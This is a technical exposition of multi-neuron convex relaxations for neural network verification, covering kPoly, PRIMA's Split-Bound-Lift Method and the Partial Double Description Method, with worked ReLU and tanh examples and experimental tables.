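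In practice, exact hulls can be much smaller than the worst-case bounds. In one run on a ReLU network, Müller and colleagues found that the exact hull of a group of three neurons had 156 inequalities on average, few enough for a solver to store easily. Chazelle's algorithm would be no faster for such a small hull, because its running time does not depend on the size of the output. Among general methods whose running time does depend on it, the best he knew of was Seidel's, which takes time $O(n^2 + h\log h)$, where $h$ is the number of faces of the hull.

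Neither bound is useful for a whole layer, because the box of pre-activations for 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ corners, about $10^{30}$, before the verifier adds any outputs.

The number of points $n$ depends on the activation and is much larger for tanh and sigmoid than for ReLU. With three neurons, for example, a box-shaped piece of the input region has 8 corners. Adding the output $y_1$, bounded by a lower and an upper line, turns each corner into two points if the lines are apart there and leaves it as one if they meet.

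| Bounds on each neuron's interval | Shape for one neuron | Corners after adding $y_1$ | after $y_2$ | after $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, as for ReLU on one side of 0 | segment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two lines that meet at one end | triangle | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Two lines that meet at neither end | quadrilateral | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The last column gives the cube of the number of corners for one neuron: $2^3$, $3^3$ and $4^3$. Müller and colleagues write that for activations such as tanh and sigmoid the number of vertices doubles with each added dimension. This is exactly right for the quadrilaterals, but for the triangles the growth factor on a box is 1.5, because the two lines meet at half of the corners.

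Both triangles and quadrilaterals occur in PRIMA, which uses DeepPoly's lines on each interval. If an interval lies on one side of 0, one line is the chord and the other is a tangent at an end of the interval, so the lines meet there and form a triangle. If 0 lies strictly inside the interval, the lines are parallel and the region is a quadrilateral. Splitting a neuron's range at 0 would give only triangles, but PRIMA splits it at the point that minimizes the area of the neuron's region. For a sigmoid on a range such as $[-0.1, 5]$, that point is to the right of 0, so the left piece is a quadrilateral.

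With three neurons, the main term of Chazelle's bound is $n^3$, so going from 8 corners per piece to 27 multiplies it by about 38, and going from 8 to 64 multiplies it by 512. These ratios don't depend on the number of pieces, because splitting each of the three neurons once gives eight pieces for any of the activations. Real pieces tend to have more corners than a box, because the inequalities that relate the pre-activations cut off the box's corners. Each corner of an input piece still produces $2^m$ corners of the polytope, where $m$ is the number of neurons whose two lines differ at that point.

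### Exact hulls for small groups of ReLUs

For ReLU the numbers are small enough that exact hulls of small groups are practical. Singh and colleagues used them in their 2019 verifier, kPoly. It first runs DeepPoly to get bounds for the whole network, then divides the neurons of each layer into blocks. It groups neurons whose triangles have large areas, since that is where the most precision can be regained.

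For each group of $k$ neurons, kPoly needs an input region $P$ that describes how the pre-activations depend on one another. The best choice would be the projection of everything known about the layer onto those $k$ variables, but this takes too long to compute. Instead, kPoly finds upper bounds on all sums $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_kx_k$ where each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and not all are 0. There are $3^k - 1$ such sums, so the region has at most 8 inequalities for two neurons and 26 for three. This region is called the octahedral input region, and PRIMA later adopted it. For the two-neuron example above, it is exactly the diamond.

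kPoly then cuts the region into $2^k$ parts according to the sign of each pre-activation. On each part every ReLU is linear, so the outputs follow exactly. The convex hull of the $2^k$ parts is the joint relaxation, and kPoly passes its inequalities on to the LP. It computes this hull only for groups of two and three. For larger groups it takes all subsets of a smaller size, computes a hull for each subset, and imposes all the resulting constraints together.

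Singh and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network with 9 layers of 200 neurons. They computed a box containing all possible outputs for one input region of radius 0.015.

| Neurons treated jointly | Volume of the output box |
|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 2 | $5.1 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 3 | $3.0 \times 10^{5}$ |

The volume falls by nine orders of magnitude, but the box has ten dimensions, one for each output of an MNIST classifier, so the average side shrinks by a factor of only about 8. Most of that gain comes from pairs, and going from pairs to triples narrows the average side by a further factor of 1.7. Narrowing a score's range by a factor of 8 can still easily decide whether a margin stays positive.

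kPoly is limited to a few groups that mostly do not overlap because, as Müller and colleagues point out, its hull computations are slow and return complicated constraints. Two neurons that never share a group get no joint constraint, however strongly they depend on each other. Larger groups would not solve this, because computing the hull directly for four ReLUs takes several minutes per group.

### Three tanh neurons: minutes or milliseconds

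Müller and colleagues report that directly computing the polytope hull of even a group of three tanh or sigmoid neurons can take minutes. PRIMA produces constraints for such a group in about 10 milliseconds by adding the outputs one at a time and using a faster, approximate hull algorithm at each step.

This difference in speed determines whether joint constraints are usable. PRIMA processed about 360 groups of three neurons while verifying a single MNIST image on a ReLU network with 5 layers of 100 neurons. The same number of tanh groups would take six hours at one minute each, but only 3.6 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. A tanh network of that size would also have more neurons to group, because tanh neurons can't be left out the way ReLUs with a fixed sign can.

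The comparison is rough, however. Müller and colleagues report the two times but no distribution over groups for tanh or sigmoid, so the speed-up is known only to be in the thousands. In addition, the direct method returns the polytope hull itself, while PRIMA's result contains that hull and can be larger, so part of the time saved may come from lower precision.

### Verification stays hard when the hulls are easy

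Computing hulls and verifying networks both involve exponential time, but for different reasons. Hull computations become slow when one hull covers many neurons, while verification is hard even for networks with very few neurons per layer, if there are enough layers.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove this for widths as small as 4 in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They construct a ReLU network that, when applied repeatedly, simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network's inputs encode the machine's tape in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. However, a verifier's input region is a box, and almost all points in a box contain other digits and so do not encode a tape. One of the four coordinates therefore becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and stays positive, so an invalid input cannot be counted as a successful computation.

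Their theorems cover different activations, and the ones about exact verification do not cover tanh or sigmoid.

| Problem | Activations covered | Width | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can some input in a region lead to an output in a bad region? | ReLU | 4 | NP-complete |
| The same for a network applied repeatedly, with no limit on the repetitions | ReLU | 4 | undecidable |
| The first problem with a tolerance δ | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish, ELU, softplus, arctan and others | 6 | NP-complete |

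With the tolerance, the answer must be yes if some output comes within δ of the bad region, and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. The theorem holds for any continuous activation that is not a polynomial, has a continuous derivative near some point where its slope is not zero, and is computable in polynomial time together with a bound on its steepness. Isac and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that an approximate form of the problem is NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues add that six neurons per layer are enough. The decidability of exact verification for tanh and sigmoid networks is still tied to Tarski's open problem, as Isac and colleagues described.

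The NP-complete problem here is finding a counterexample, which is easy to check once found. Certification means proving that no counterexample exists, so *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev) describes it as coNP-hard in general. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check.

In a network of width 4, the work of computing a layer's joint hull has a fixed upper limit, because the hull has 8 dimensions and an octahedral region for four neurons has at most 80 inequalities. A verifier could therefore, in theory, compute a joint hull for every layer and solve the resulting LP in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, this procedure must leave some networks of width 4 unsettled, or it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The theorem does not establish how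 often this happens on trained classifiers, because the networks in the proof were built to simulate computations.

A small network shows how exact hulls can still fail. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, and the output is the first of these minus the other two. Since $p+q = |x|$ and $p-q = x$, the first equals $|x|$ and the other two sum to $|x|$, so the output is 0 for every input.

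The pairs $(p, q)$ that can occur lie on two line segments, which join (0, 0) to (1, 0) and to (0, 1). Their convex hull is the triangle with those three corners, and it contains (0.5, 0.5), where $p+q$ is 1 and $p-q$ is 0. Even if the verifier evaluates the second layer exactly at that point, the output is 1.

*On the Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) states that even the most precise single-neuron relaxation is incomplete for general ReLU networks, a limit known as the single-neuron convex barrier. In this small network, the relaxation treats all neurons of each layer jointly and exactly, but the upper bound on the output is still 1 instead of 0, and a faster hull algorithm would not change it.

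## The Split-Bound-Lift Method: adding one output at a time

PRIMA works through a network one activation layer at a time. In each layer it picks small, overlapping groups of neurons, encloses the inputs of each group in an octahedral region, and computes a polytope that contains the group's inputs and outputs. It then adds the inequalities of these polytopes to the LP. PRIMA does this only for images that DeepPoly cannot certify alone. Most of the difficulty is in computing the polytopes, which the Split-Bound-Lift Method (SBLM) makes manageable by adding the outputs one at a time.

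### Choosing the groups

A layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three, far too many to process. Müller and colleagues limit the number with three parameters: the group size $k$, the partition size $n_s$ and the overlap $s$. PRIMA sorts the neurons by the area of their single-neuron relaxations and cuts the sorted list into sets of $n_s$ neurons. It then selects groups of $k$ neurons within each set so that no two groups share more than $s$ neurons.

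With $n_s = 10$, $k = 3$ and $s = 1$, each neuron has nine possible partners and uses up two of them in every group it joins, so it can belong to at most four groups. The set therefore has at most 13 of the 120 possible groups. With $s = 2$ there is no restriction, because two different groups of three never share more than two neurons.

Overlap is useful because the LP imposes the constraints of all groups at once. If one group contains neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another contains 3, 4 and 5, the constraints of both groups restrict neuron 3. This indirectly relates neurons 1 and 4, although no single inequality contains both.

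Müller and colleagues tried several settings on 100 MNIST images and a ReLU network with 5 layers of 100 neurons, at radius 0.026:

| $n_s$ | $k$ | $s$ | Images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no groups | 1 | – | 21 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 26 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 28 | 67.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 28 | 54.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 16.6 |

A few small groups give the full gain here. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 increases the maximum number of groups per set of 20 from 60 to 1,140, but makes verification ten times slower with no further gain. Groups of four don't help either, although SBLM and its hull routine process each one in under 50 milliseconds.

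The number of groups matters more than exactly which groups are chosen. In another test, on a convolutional ReLU network for CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues measured how much the groups raised the lower bound on the margin. Random groups gave about 10% less improvement than the same number of groups selected by PRIMA, and about twice as many were needed to match PRIMA's result. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to neurons that random selection leaves out. Keeping only a tenth of PRIMA's own groups preserved 37% of the improvement.

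Given that last figure, a verifier might save time by treating only some of a layer's neurons jointly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons and applying multi-neuron bounds only to those.

For ReLU, PRIMA usually makes $n_s$ large enough to put the whole layer in one set. For tanh and sigmoid, Müller and colleagues use $n_s = 10$, so in a layer of 100 neurons, at most 450 of the 4,950 pairs (9%) can share a group. They did not publish a parameter study for these activations, so it is unclear whether larger sets would certify more images.

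### Bounding the inputs of a group

PRIMA uses the octahedral input region that Singh and colleagues used in kPoly, and gets the region's bounds from DeepPoly. A group of three neurons has 26 bounds. Six of these are the ordinary pre-activation bounds, so each group needs up to 20 new ones.

Octahedral regions capture some dependencies better than others. If the two pre-activations are always equal, $x_2 = x_1$, the limits on $x_1 - x_2$ are both 0, and the region is exactly the true line segment. If instead $x_2 = 2x_1$, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1, the true set is again a segment, but the tightest octahedral region is a parallelogram with corners (−1, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2). Its area is 4, half that of the box. No later step can recover this loss, because SBLM treats every point of the input region as possible.

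### The recursive procedure

SBLM needs the range of each neuron cut into pieces, usually two, and a lower and an upper line on each piece. It also needs an order for the outputs, which PRIMA picks at random. Starting from the input region $P$ and the full list of outputs, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the list is empty, return $P$.
2. Otherwise, remove the first output $y_j$ from the list. For each piece of neuron $j$'s range, intersect $P$ with that piece and run the whole procedure on the result with the shortened list.
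3. Extend each polytope that comes back by the coordinate $y_j$, and add the two lines that bound $y_j$ on its piece.
4. Return the convex hull of these polytopes.

The cuts form a tree. With two pieces per neuron, they divide the input region into $2^k$ parts, all still in $k$ dimensions. SBLM then works back up the tree, adding one output at each level, starting with the last neuron's. Two parts that differ only in that neuron's piece are siblings. SBLM adds the neuron's output to both and merges them in $k+1$ dimensions. Pairs of merged polytopes are siblings at the next level, where SBLM adds another output and merges them in $k+2$ dimensions. Only the final hull, at the top of the tree, has the full $2k$ dimensions.

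| Group size | Parts of the input region | Hulls, from the bottom of the tree to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 in three dimensions, 1 in four |
| 3 | 8 | 4 in four dimensions, 2 in five, 1 in six |
| 4 | 16 | 8 in five dimensions, 4 in six, 2 in seven, 1 in eight |

### Two ReLUs, from five inequalities to six

Müller and colleagues illustrate the method with two ReLUs whose pre-activations satisfy

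$$x_1+x_2\ge-2,\quad -x_1+x_2\ge-2,\quad x_1-x_2\ge-2,\quad -x_1-x_2\ge-2,\quad x_2\le 1.2.$$

This is the diamond from the previous section with its top cut off. Its corners are (2, 0), (0.8, 1.2), (−0.8, 1.2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

**Split.** SBLM cuts the region at $x_1 = 0$ and then cuts each half at $x_2 = 0$. In the left half, where $x_1 \le 0$, the upper part is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2) and (0, 1.2). The lower part is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The right half is the mirror image.

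**Add $y_2$.** On the upper part the second ReLU passes its input on, so $y_2 = x_2$. On the lower part $y_2 = 0$. In the three coordinates $(x_1, x_2, y_2)$ both parts are still flat, a tilted quadrilateral and a horizontal triangle with a common edge from (0, 0, 0) to (−2, 0, 0). Their convex hull is a pyramid. The quadrilateral is its base and (0, −2, 0) is its tip. It has five sides:

$$x_1\le 0,\quad y_2\ge 0,\quad y_2\ge x_2,\quad y_2\le 0.375x_2+0.75,\quad y_2\le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1.$$

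We can check this list by substituting the five corners into the inequalities. All five corners satisfy every inequality, and each inequality holds with equality at three or four of them, which is enough to determine a side.

The fourth inequality is the upper edge of the second neuron's own triangle on $[-2, 1.2]$. The fifth is new and relates $y_2$ to the other neuron's input. At $(x_1, x_2) = (-1, 0)$, the fifth inequality allows $y_2$ up to 0.5, while the triangle allows up to 0.75.

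On the right half, the same step gives the same inequalities with $-x_1$ in place of $x_1$.

**Add $y_1$.** The first ReLU outputs 0 on the left half and $x_1$ on the right half. SBLM adds $y_1 = 0$ to the left pyramid and $y_1 = x_1$ to the right one, then takes the hull of both in four dimensions:

$$y_1\ge 0,\quad y_1\ge x_1,\quad y_2\ge 0,\quad y_2\ge x_2,\quad y_2\le 0.375x_2+0.75,\quad y_1+y_2\le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1.$$

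The last inequality combines the new inequalities from the two halves. It becomes the left half's condition when $y_1 = 0$ and the right half's condition, $y_2 \le \frac12(x_2 - x_1) + 1$, when $y_1 = x_1$.

The six inequalities must also exclude every point outside the hull. A corner of a four-dimensional polytope is a point where at least four inequalities hold with equality. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and solving for each choice leaves exactly seven points that also satisfy the other inequalities. These are the five corners of the input region, together with (0, 0) and (0, 1.2), each with its true ReLU outputs, so the six inequalities describe the exact hull.

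The list omits the original limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the upper edge of the first neuron's triangle, $y_1 \le \frac12 x_1 + 1$, because they follow from the other constraints. For the upper edge, $y_2$ is at least 0 and at least $x_2$, so it is at least $\frac12 x_2$, and subtracting this from the joint inequality gives the bound on $y_1$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the two separate triangles allow $y_1 + y_2$ up to 1.75, while the joint region allows only up to 1.

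### Where PRIMA splits a tanh neuron

PRIMA splits the range $[l, u]$ of a tanh neuron at the point $c$ that minimises the total area between DeepPoly's lines on $[l, c]$ and on $[c, u]$.

In the example, the second neuron's input ranges over $[-2, 1.2]$. If the neuron computes tanh, the best choice is $c = 0$. The two areas are 0.823 and 0.281, for a total of 1.103, compared with 5.03 for DeepPoly's two lines on the whole range. Moving $c$ slightly to the right makes the total jump to 1.93, because the left piece then contains 0 in its interior and its triangle becomes a parallelogram with twice the area.

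On lopsided ranges, the best split point can be far from 0. For tanh on $[-0.1, 3]$, splitting at 0 gives a total area of 1.448, nearly all of it to the right of the split. Splitting at $c \approx 0.77$ reduces the total to 0.573, but the lifted parts then have more corners, which PRIMA's rule does not account for.

### The first lifting step with tanh

Keep the same input region and replace both ReLUs with tanh. The first neuron's range is $[-2, 2]$, and its best split point is also 0, so the four parts are the same as before. Only the lines change. Rounded to three decimals, they are

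$$0.071x_2-0.823\;\le\; y_2\;\le\; 0.482x_2 \qquad\text{for } -2\le x_2\le 0,$$

$$0.695x_2\;\le\; y_2\;\le\; 0.305x_2+0.468 \qquad\text{for } 0\le x_2\le 1.2.$$

On the left piece, the lower line is the tangent at −2 and the upper one is the chord. On the right piece, the lower line is the chord and the upper one is the tangent at 1.2. The two lines meet at the outer end of each piece and are farthest apart at 0.

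| Part of the left half | Corner $(x_1, x_2)$ | $y_2$ with ReLU | $y_2$ with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 to 0.468 |
| Upper | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 to 0.468 |
| Upper | (−0.8, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.834 |
| Upper | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.834 |
| Lower | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.823 to 0 |
| Lower | (−2, 0) | 0 | −0.823 to 0 |
| Lower | (0, −2) | 0 | −0.964 |

Both lifted parts are flat with ReLU but are solid wedges with tanh. The upper wedge has 6 corners and a volume of 0.449, and the lower one has 5 corners and a volume of 1.097. Their hull has 7 corners and 7 sides, compared with 5 of each for ReLU.

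Three of the seven sides restrict only the inputs: $x_1 \le 0$, $x_1 - x_2 \ge -2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge -2$. The other four involve only $x_2$ and $y_2$:

$$y_2\le 0.305x_2+0.468,\quad y_2\le 0.716x_2+0.468,\quad y_2\ge 0.071x_2-0.823,\quad y_2\ge 1.380x_2-0.823.$$

None of them relates $y_2$ to $x_1$. For ReLU, that relation came from the corner (−2, 0), where the output had to be 0. The true tanh output there is also 0, but the lines allow anything from −0.823 to 0.468. So this first step adds no constraints beyond those of the second neuron's own region.

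The next step does tighten the bound on $y_1$. At the corner (−0.8, 1.2), the first neuron's own region allows $y_1$ up to 0.108, while the joint region allows it only up to −0.386. The true value is −0.664. The improvement depends on the cut at $x_2 = 1.2$, which creates a corner away from the axes. On the full diamond, with the same kind of lines, the joint region would be no tighter than the two separate regions, even with an exact hull routine. The gap between the lines also causes the loss for sigmoid.

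### What an activation has to provide

To handle an activation, SBLM needs only a set of pieces that cover the neuron's range and, on each piece, at least one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. The pieces and bounds may depend on the pre-activation bounds, as they do for tanh. The activation does not have to be S-shaped, increasing or smooth.

Müller and colleagues note that the method also works with several lines on each side and with more than two pieces, but for tanh and sigmoid they use two pieces with one pair of lines each. In the example, one extra line per piece would help considerably. The tangent to tanh at 0, $y_2 = x_2$, is a valid lower line for $x_2 \le 0$ and a valid upper line for $x_2 \ge 0$.

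Adding it forces $y_2 = 0$ at $x_2 = 0$ and reduces the total area from 1.103 to 0.582. The lifted parts still have 6 and 5 corners, because each pair of corners above $x_2 = 0$ merges into one and two new corners appear where the old and new lines cross. The relation between the neurons also returns. At (−2, 0), the hull now allows only $y_2 = 0$, while the second neuron's own region allows values up to 0.261.

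Using more pieces also tightens the region, but it takes more computation. With DeepPoly's original lines, an additional split at −1 would reduce the area to 0.517. However, with three pieces per neuron, a group of three neurons has 27 parts instead of 8.

The pieces can be multidimensional regions as well as intervals. For max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, PRIMA uses one region for each input, containing the points where that input is the largest. Within each region, the output equals that input, so the bounds are exact. With $d$ inputs, each node of the tree has $d$ branches instead of two. ERAN, the verifier from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, uses PRIMA's joint constraints for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling.

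### Why one output at a time is faster and tighter

With an exact hull routine, SBLM would return the same polytope as a method that adds all outputs at once, because siblings lie in the same piece of every neuron whose output is still missing. When SBLM later adds $y_1$, for example, the same two lines apply to both siblings. Since these bounds are linear, averaging points before adding $y_1$ gives the same result as averaging them afterward. The order in which SBLM adds the outputs doesn't change the result either.

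The order of the work affects precision because PRIMA's hull routine, the Partial Double Description Method, is exact in up to three dimensions but approximate beyond that. Müller and colleagues report that it loses precision only slowly in higher dimensions. Merging the four parts of a two-neuron group directly, two at a time, would take three hulls, all in four dimensions. With SBLM, two of the three are in three dimensions and therefore exact.

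For groups of three, the size PRIMA normally uses, the guarantee no longer applies to any step, because even the first hulls have four dimensions. The remaining advantage is that SBLM computes only one hull in six dimensions, whereas merging the eight parts directly would take seven.

SBLM is fast partly because it works in lower dimensions and partly because it handles fewer corners. In the tanh example, adding both outputs at once would give the four parts 36 corners in total. SBLM removes redundant corners after the first step. The two wedges of each half have 11 corners between them, and their hull has 7. Adding $y_1$ gives each half 12 corners, so the final hull starts from 24 instead of 36.

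Müller and colleagues measured the effect on the ReLU network with 5 layers of 100 neurons:

| Method for the joint constraints | Images verified, of 100 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hull, all outputs at once | 28 | 133.3 |
| SBLM with exact hulls | 28 | 107.0 |
| SBLM with the approximate routine | 28 | 15.5 |

SBLM alone cuts the running time by only 20%, and the approximate routine accounts for most of the remaining reduction. ReLU is probably the least favourable case for SBLM, since its exact bounds never gain corners when an output is added. For tanh and sigmoid, Müller and colleagues report only the combined time for SBLM and the approximate routine, so SBLM's own contribution is unknown.

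## The Partial Double Description Method: a fast hull that is allowed to be too large

Each time SBLM merges two sibling polytopes, it has to convert their combined corners into the inequalities of the convex hull. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026) counts this conversion among the main bottlenecks in neural network verification. The Partial Double Description Method (PDDM) saves time by looking for only some of the inequalities. Every inequality it returns holds on both polytopes, so the resulting region contains the hull but can be larger.

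### Turning a hull into an intersection

PDDM works on the dual of each polytope. For a polytope $P$ with the origin in its interior, the dual is

$$P^* = \{y : x\cdot y \le 1 \text{ for every } x \in P\}.$$

It is enough to check this condition at the corners of $P$, because $x \cdot y$ is linear in $x$. Each corner of $P$ therefore gives one inequality of $P^*$.

Let $P$ be the diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The corners give $y_1 \le 1$, $y_2 \le 1$, $y_1 \ge -1$ and $y_2 \ge -1$, so $P^*$ is a square. Each corner of the square gives one side of the diamond; for example, (1, 1) gives $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Taking the dual twice returns the original polytope, so a program that stores both the corners and the inequalities only has to swap the two lists to get the dual.

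Duality reverses inclusion because a larger polytope imposes more conditions on $y$, so its dual is smaller. For example, if we double the width of the diamond, the width of the square halves.

A point $y$ belongs to the dual of the hull of $P$ and $Q$ exactly when $x \cdot y \le 1$ for every $x$ in $P$ and every $x$ in $Q$, which means that $y$ lies in both $P^*$ and $Q^*$. The dual of the hull is therefore $P^* \cap Q^*$, and its corners give the inequalities that SBLM needs.

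Let $Q$ have the corners (2, 0), (0, 4), (−½, 0) and (0, −½). Its dual is the rectangle with $-2 \le y_1 \le \frac12$ and $-2 \le y_2 \le \frac14$. The intersection with the square is the rectangle with $-1 \le y_1 \le \frac12$ and $-1 \le y_2 \le \frac14$. Its corner (½, ¼) gives the inequality $\frac12 x_1 + \frac14 x_2 \le 1$, which bounds the hull along the side from (2, 0) to (0, 4). The hull is the quadrilateral with corners (2, 0), (0, 4), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

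SBLM's siblings lie on opposite sides of a cut, so no point is strictly inside both and can serve as their common origin. PRIMA avoids this problem by adding a coordinate fixed at 1, which turns a polytope in $d$ dimensions into a cone in $d+1$ dimensions with its tip at the origin. The polytope's corners become rays of the cone. The steps are the same as for the polygons here.

### Why adding inequalities one at a time is slow

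We can read off the corners of a rectangle directly, but in general an algorithm has to compute the corners of $P^* \cap Q^*$ from its inequalities. The classical double description method, from 1953, starts with $P^*$ and adds the inequalities of $Q^*$ one at a time. After each addition, it updates the complete list of corners by discarding those that violate the new inequality and adding one wherever the new boundary crosses an edge.

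If half of $n$ corners violate the inequality, up to $n^2/4$ edges can cross the boundary. Each crossing adds a corner, so the next step can start from a longer list. Müller and colleagues describe the overall growth as exponential in the number of inequalities. Allamigeon and colleagues point out that the intermediate polyhedra can have exponentially more corners than the final one.

For example, the 40 inequalities $0 \le y_i \le 1$ describe a 20-dimensional cube with 1,048,576 corners. Adding $y_1 + \dots + y_{20} \le 1$ leaves only 21 of them. If the method adds the sum inequality before the upper limits $y_i \le 1$, it never has to list all the cube's corners, but a good order is not always known in advance.

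### Adding them all at once

PDDM keeps a complete list of inequalities for each dual polytope, but only a partial list of points. Every listed point must satisfy all the inequalities. The list may leave out corners, and it may include points that are not corners. Müller and colleagues call this pair of lists a partial double description. To merge two polytopes, PDDM takes the following steps:

1. Swap the lists of each polytope to obtain $P^*$ and $Q^*$.
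2. Test every listed point of $P^*$ against all the inequalities of $Q^*$. Keep the points that satisfy them all, and call a point "inside" if it satisfies them all strictly.
3. Shoot a ray from each inside point towards each point of $P^*$ that violates an inequality. Record where the ray first meets the boundary of $Q^*$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with $P^*$ and $Q^*$ exchanged.
5. Merge the points from both directions and remove redundant ones.
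6. Swap the lists back. Each remaining point is now an inequality that holds on $P$ and on $Q$.

In the example, (−1, −1) is the only corner of the square inside $Q^*$. Rays from there to the other three corners leave $Q^*$ at (½, −1), (−1, ¼) and (¼, ¼). The diagonal ray reaches the line $y_2 = \frac14$ before the line $y_1 = \frac12$, so it stops at (¼, ¼) and misses the true corner (½, ¼).

That point is a corner of $Q^*$ and lies inside the square, so the other direction includes it from the start. Rays from (½, ¼) to the remaining corners of $Q^*$ give (−1, ¼), (½, −1) and (−8/9, −1), but not (−1, −1). Together, the two directions give all four corners and two extra points.

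| Point | Starting from | Inequalities that hold with equality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | $P^*$ | $y_1 \ge -1$, $y_2 \ge -1$ | $-x_1 - x_2 \le 1$ |
| (½, −1) | both | $y_1 \le \frac12$, $y_2 \ge -1$ | $\frac12 x_1 - x_2 \le 1$ |
| (−1, ¼) | both | $y_1 \ge -1$, $y_2 \le \frac14$ | $-x_1 + \frac14 x_2 \le 1$ |
| (½, ¼) | $Q^*$ | $y_1 \le \frac12$, $y_2 \le \frac14$ | $\frac12 x_1 + \frac14 x_2 \le 1$ |
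| (¼, ¼) | $P^*$ | $y_2 \le \frac14$ | removed |
| (−8/9, −1) | $Q^*$ | $y_2 \ge -1$ | removed |

PDDM uses the third column to decide which points to remove. It drops a point if another point meets at least the same inequalities with equality. A true corner on the list always survives this test, because no other point can meet all of its inequalities with equality.

The usual rule keeps only points that meet enough inequalities with equality to be corners. On a partial list, that rule could delete every point, since the list might contain no corners. PDDM's rule always keeps at least one point, but it can lose precision. If two points lie on the same edge and the list contains neither endpoint, PDDM keeps only one of them.

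### What a missed corner costs

If PDDM used only the direction that starts from the square, it would have (¼, ¼) instead of (½, ¼), and the hull would have the side $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$ instead of $\frac12 x_1 + \frac14 x_2 \le 1$. Both inequalities hold on $P$ and $Q$, but $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$ is weaker. The region would extend to (10/3, 2/3), and its area would grow by 44%, from 7.5 to 10.83.

Removing redundant points at this stage would make the result much worse. The point (−1, ¼) also lies on $y_2 = \frac14$ and satisfies a second inequality with equality, so PDDM would drop (¼, ¼). The three remaining inequalities would leave the region unbounded towards the upper right. Müller and colleagues found that combining both directions was crucial for precision in their experiments. In one of their drawings, the two starting lists are so incomplete that together they do not cover the intersection,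 but the combined result is still exact.

PDDM's result is sound no matter how many corners it misses. Each ray runs between two points of $P^*$, so every point on it satisfies the inequalities of $P^*$. The ray starts inside $Q^*$ and PDDM stops at the first boundary, so the recorded point satisfies those of $Q^*$ too. All listed points therefore lie in the intersection of $P^*$ and $Q^*$, and so does the region they span. Because duality reverses inclusion, the resulting region in the original space contains the convex hull of $P$ and $Q$, though it may be larger.

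An approximation that left out some corners of $P$ and $Q$ would be too small and could exclude real behaviour of the network. Müller and colleagues note that earlier approximate hull algorithms either were unsound in this way or still took exponential time.

Checking a result for soundness is also easy, because it only requires substituting the corners of both polytopes into each inequality. Checking that no inequality is missing is much harder. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, it is an open question whether a list of corners always has a proof of completeness that a computer can check in polynomial time. Verification does not need such a proof, because a missing inequality makes the approximation less precise but never makes a certificate false.

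### Three dimensions and four

Müller and colleagues state that PDDM is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions if it starts from complete lists. They argue from the fact that, in three dimensions, a corner of $P^* \cap Q^*$ is a point where three independent inequalities hold with equality. Each inequality comes from $P^*$ or $Q^*$, so at least two come from the same polytope.

- If all three come from $P^*$, the point is a corner of $P^*$ and is already on its list.
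- If two come from $P^*$ and one from $Q^*$, the point lies on an edge of $P^*$, where a boundary of $Q^*$ cuts it. The ends of the edge are corners of $P^*$, and the ray between them finds the cut.
- The other two cases are the same with $P^*$ and $Q^*$ exchanged.

In four dimensions, two inequalities from each polytope can define a corner. That corner lies on a two-dimensional face of both $P^*$ and $Q^*$, but not on an edge of either. A ray between two corners can cross such a face anywhere, so it reaches the right point only by coincidence.

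Two boxes are enough to show the loss:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P^*$ | −2 to 1 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| $Q^*$ | −1 to 2 | −1 to 3 | −2 to 1 | −2 to 1 |
| Intersection | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

The intersection has 16 corners, six of which take two inequalities from each box. PDDM finds four of these six because some rays happen to reach two boundaries at once. It misses the other two, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1).

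For the first of these, the ray in $P^*$ starts at (1, 1, −1, −1) and points toward (1, 1, 2, 3). It stops at $y_4 = 1$, when $y_3$ is only 0.5. The ray in $Q^*$ fails in the same way. The true hull of $P$ and $Q$ is the set where $|x_1|+|x_2|+|x_3|+|x_4| \le 1$. PDDM's version lacks two of the true hull's 16 sides and has 12.5% more volume.

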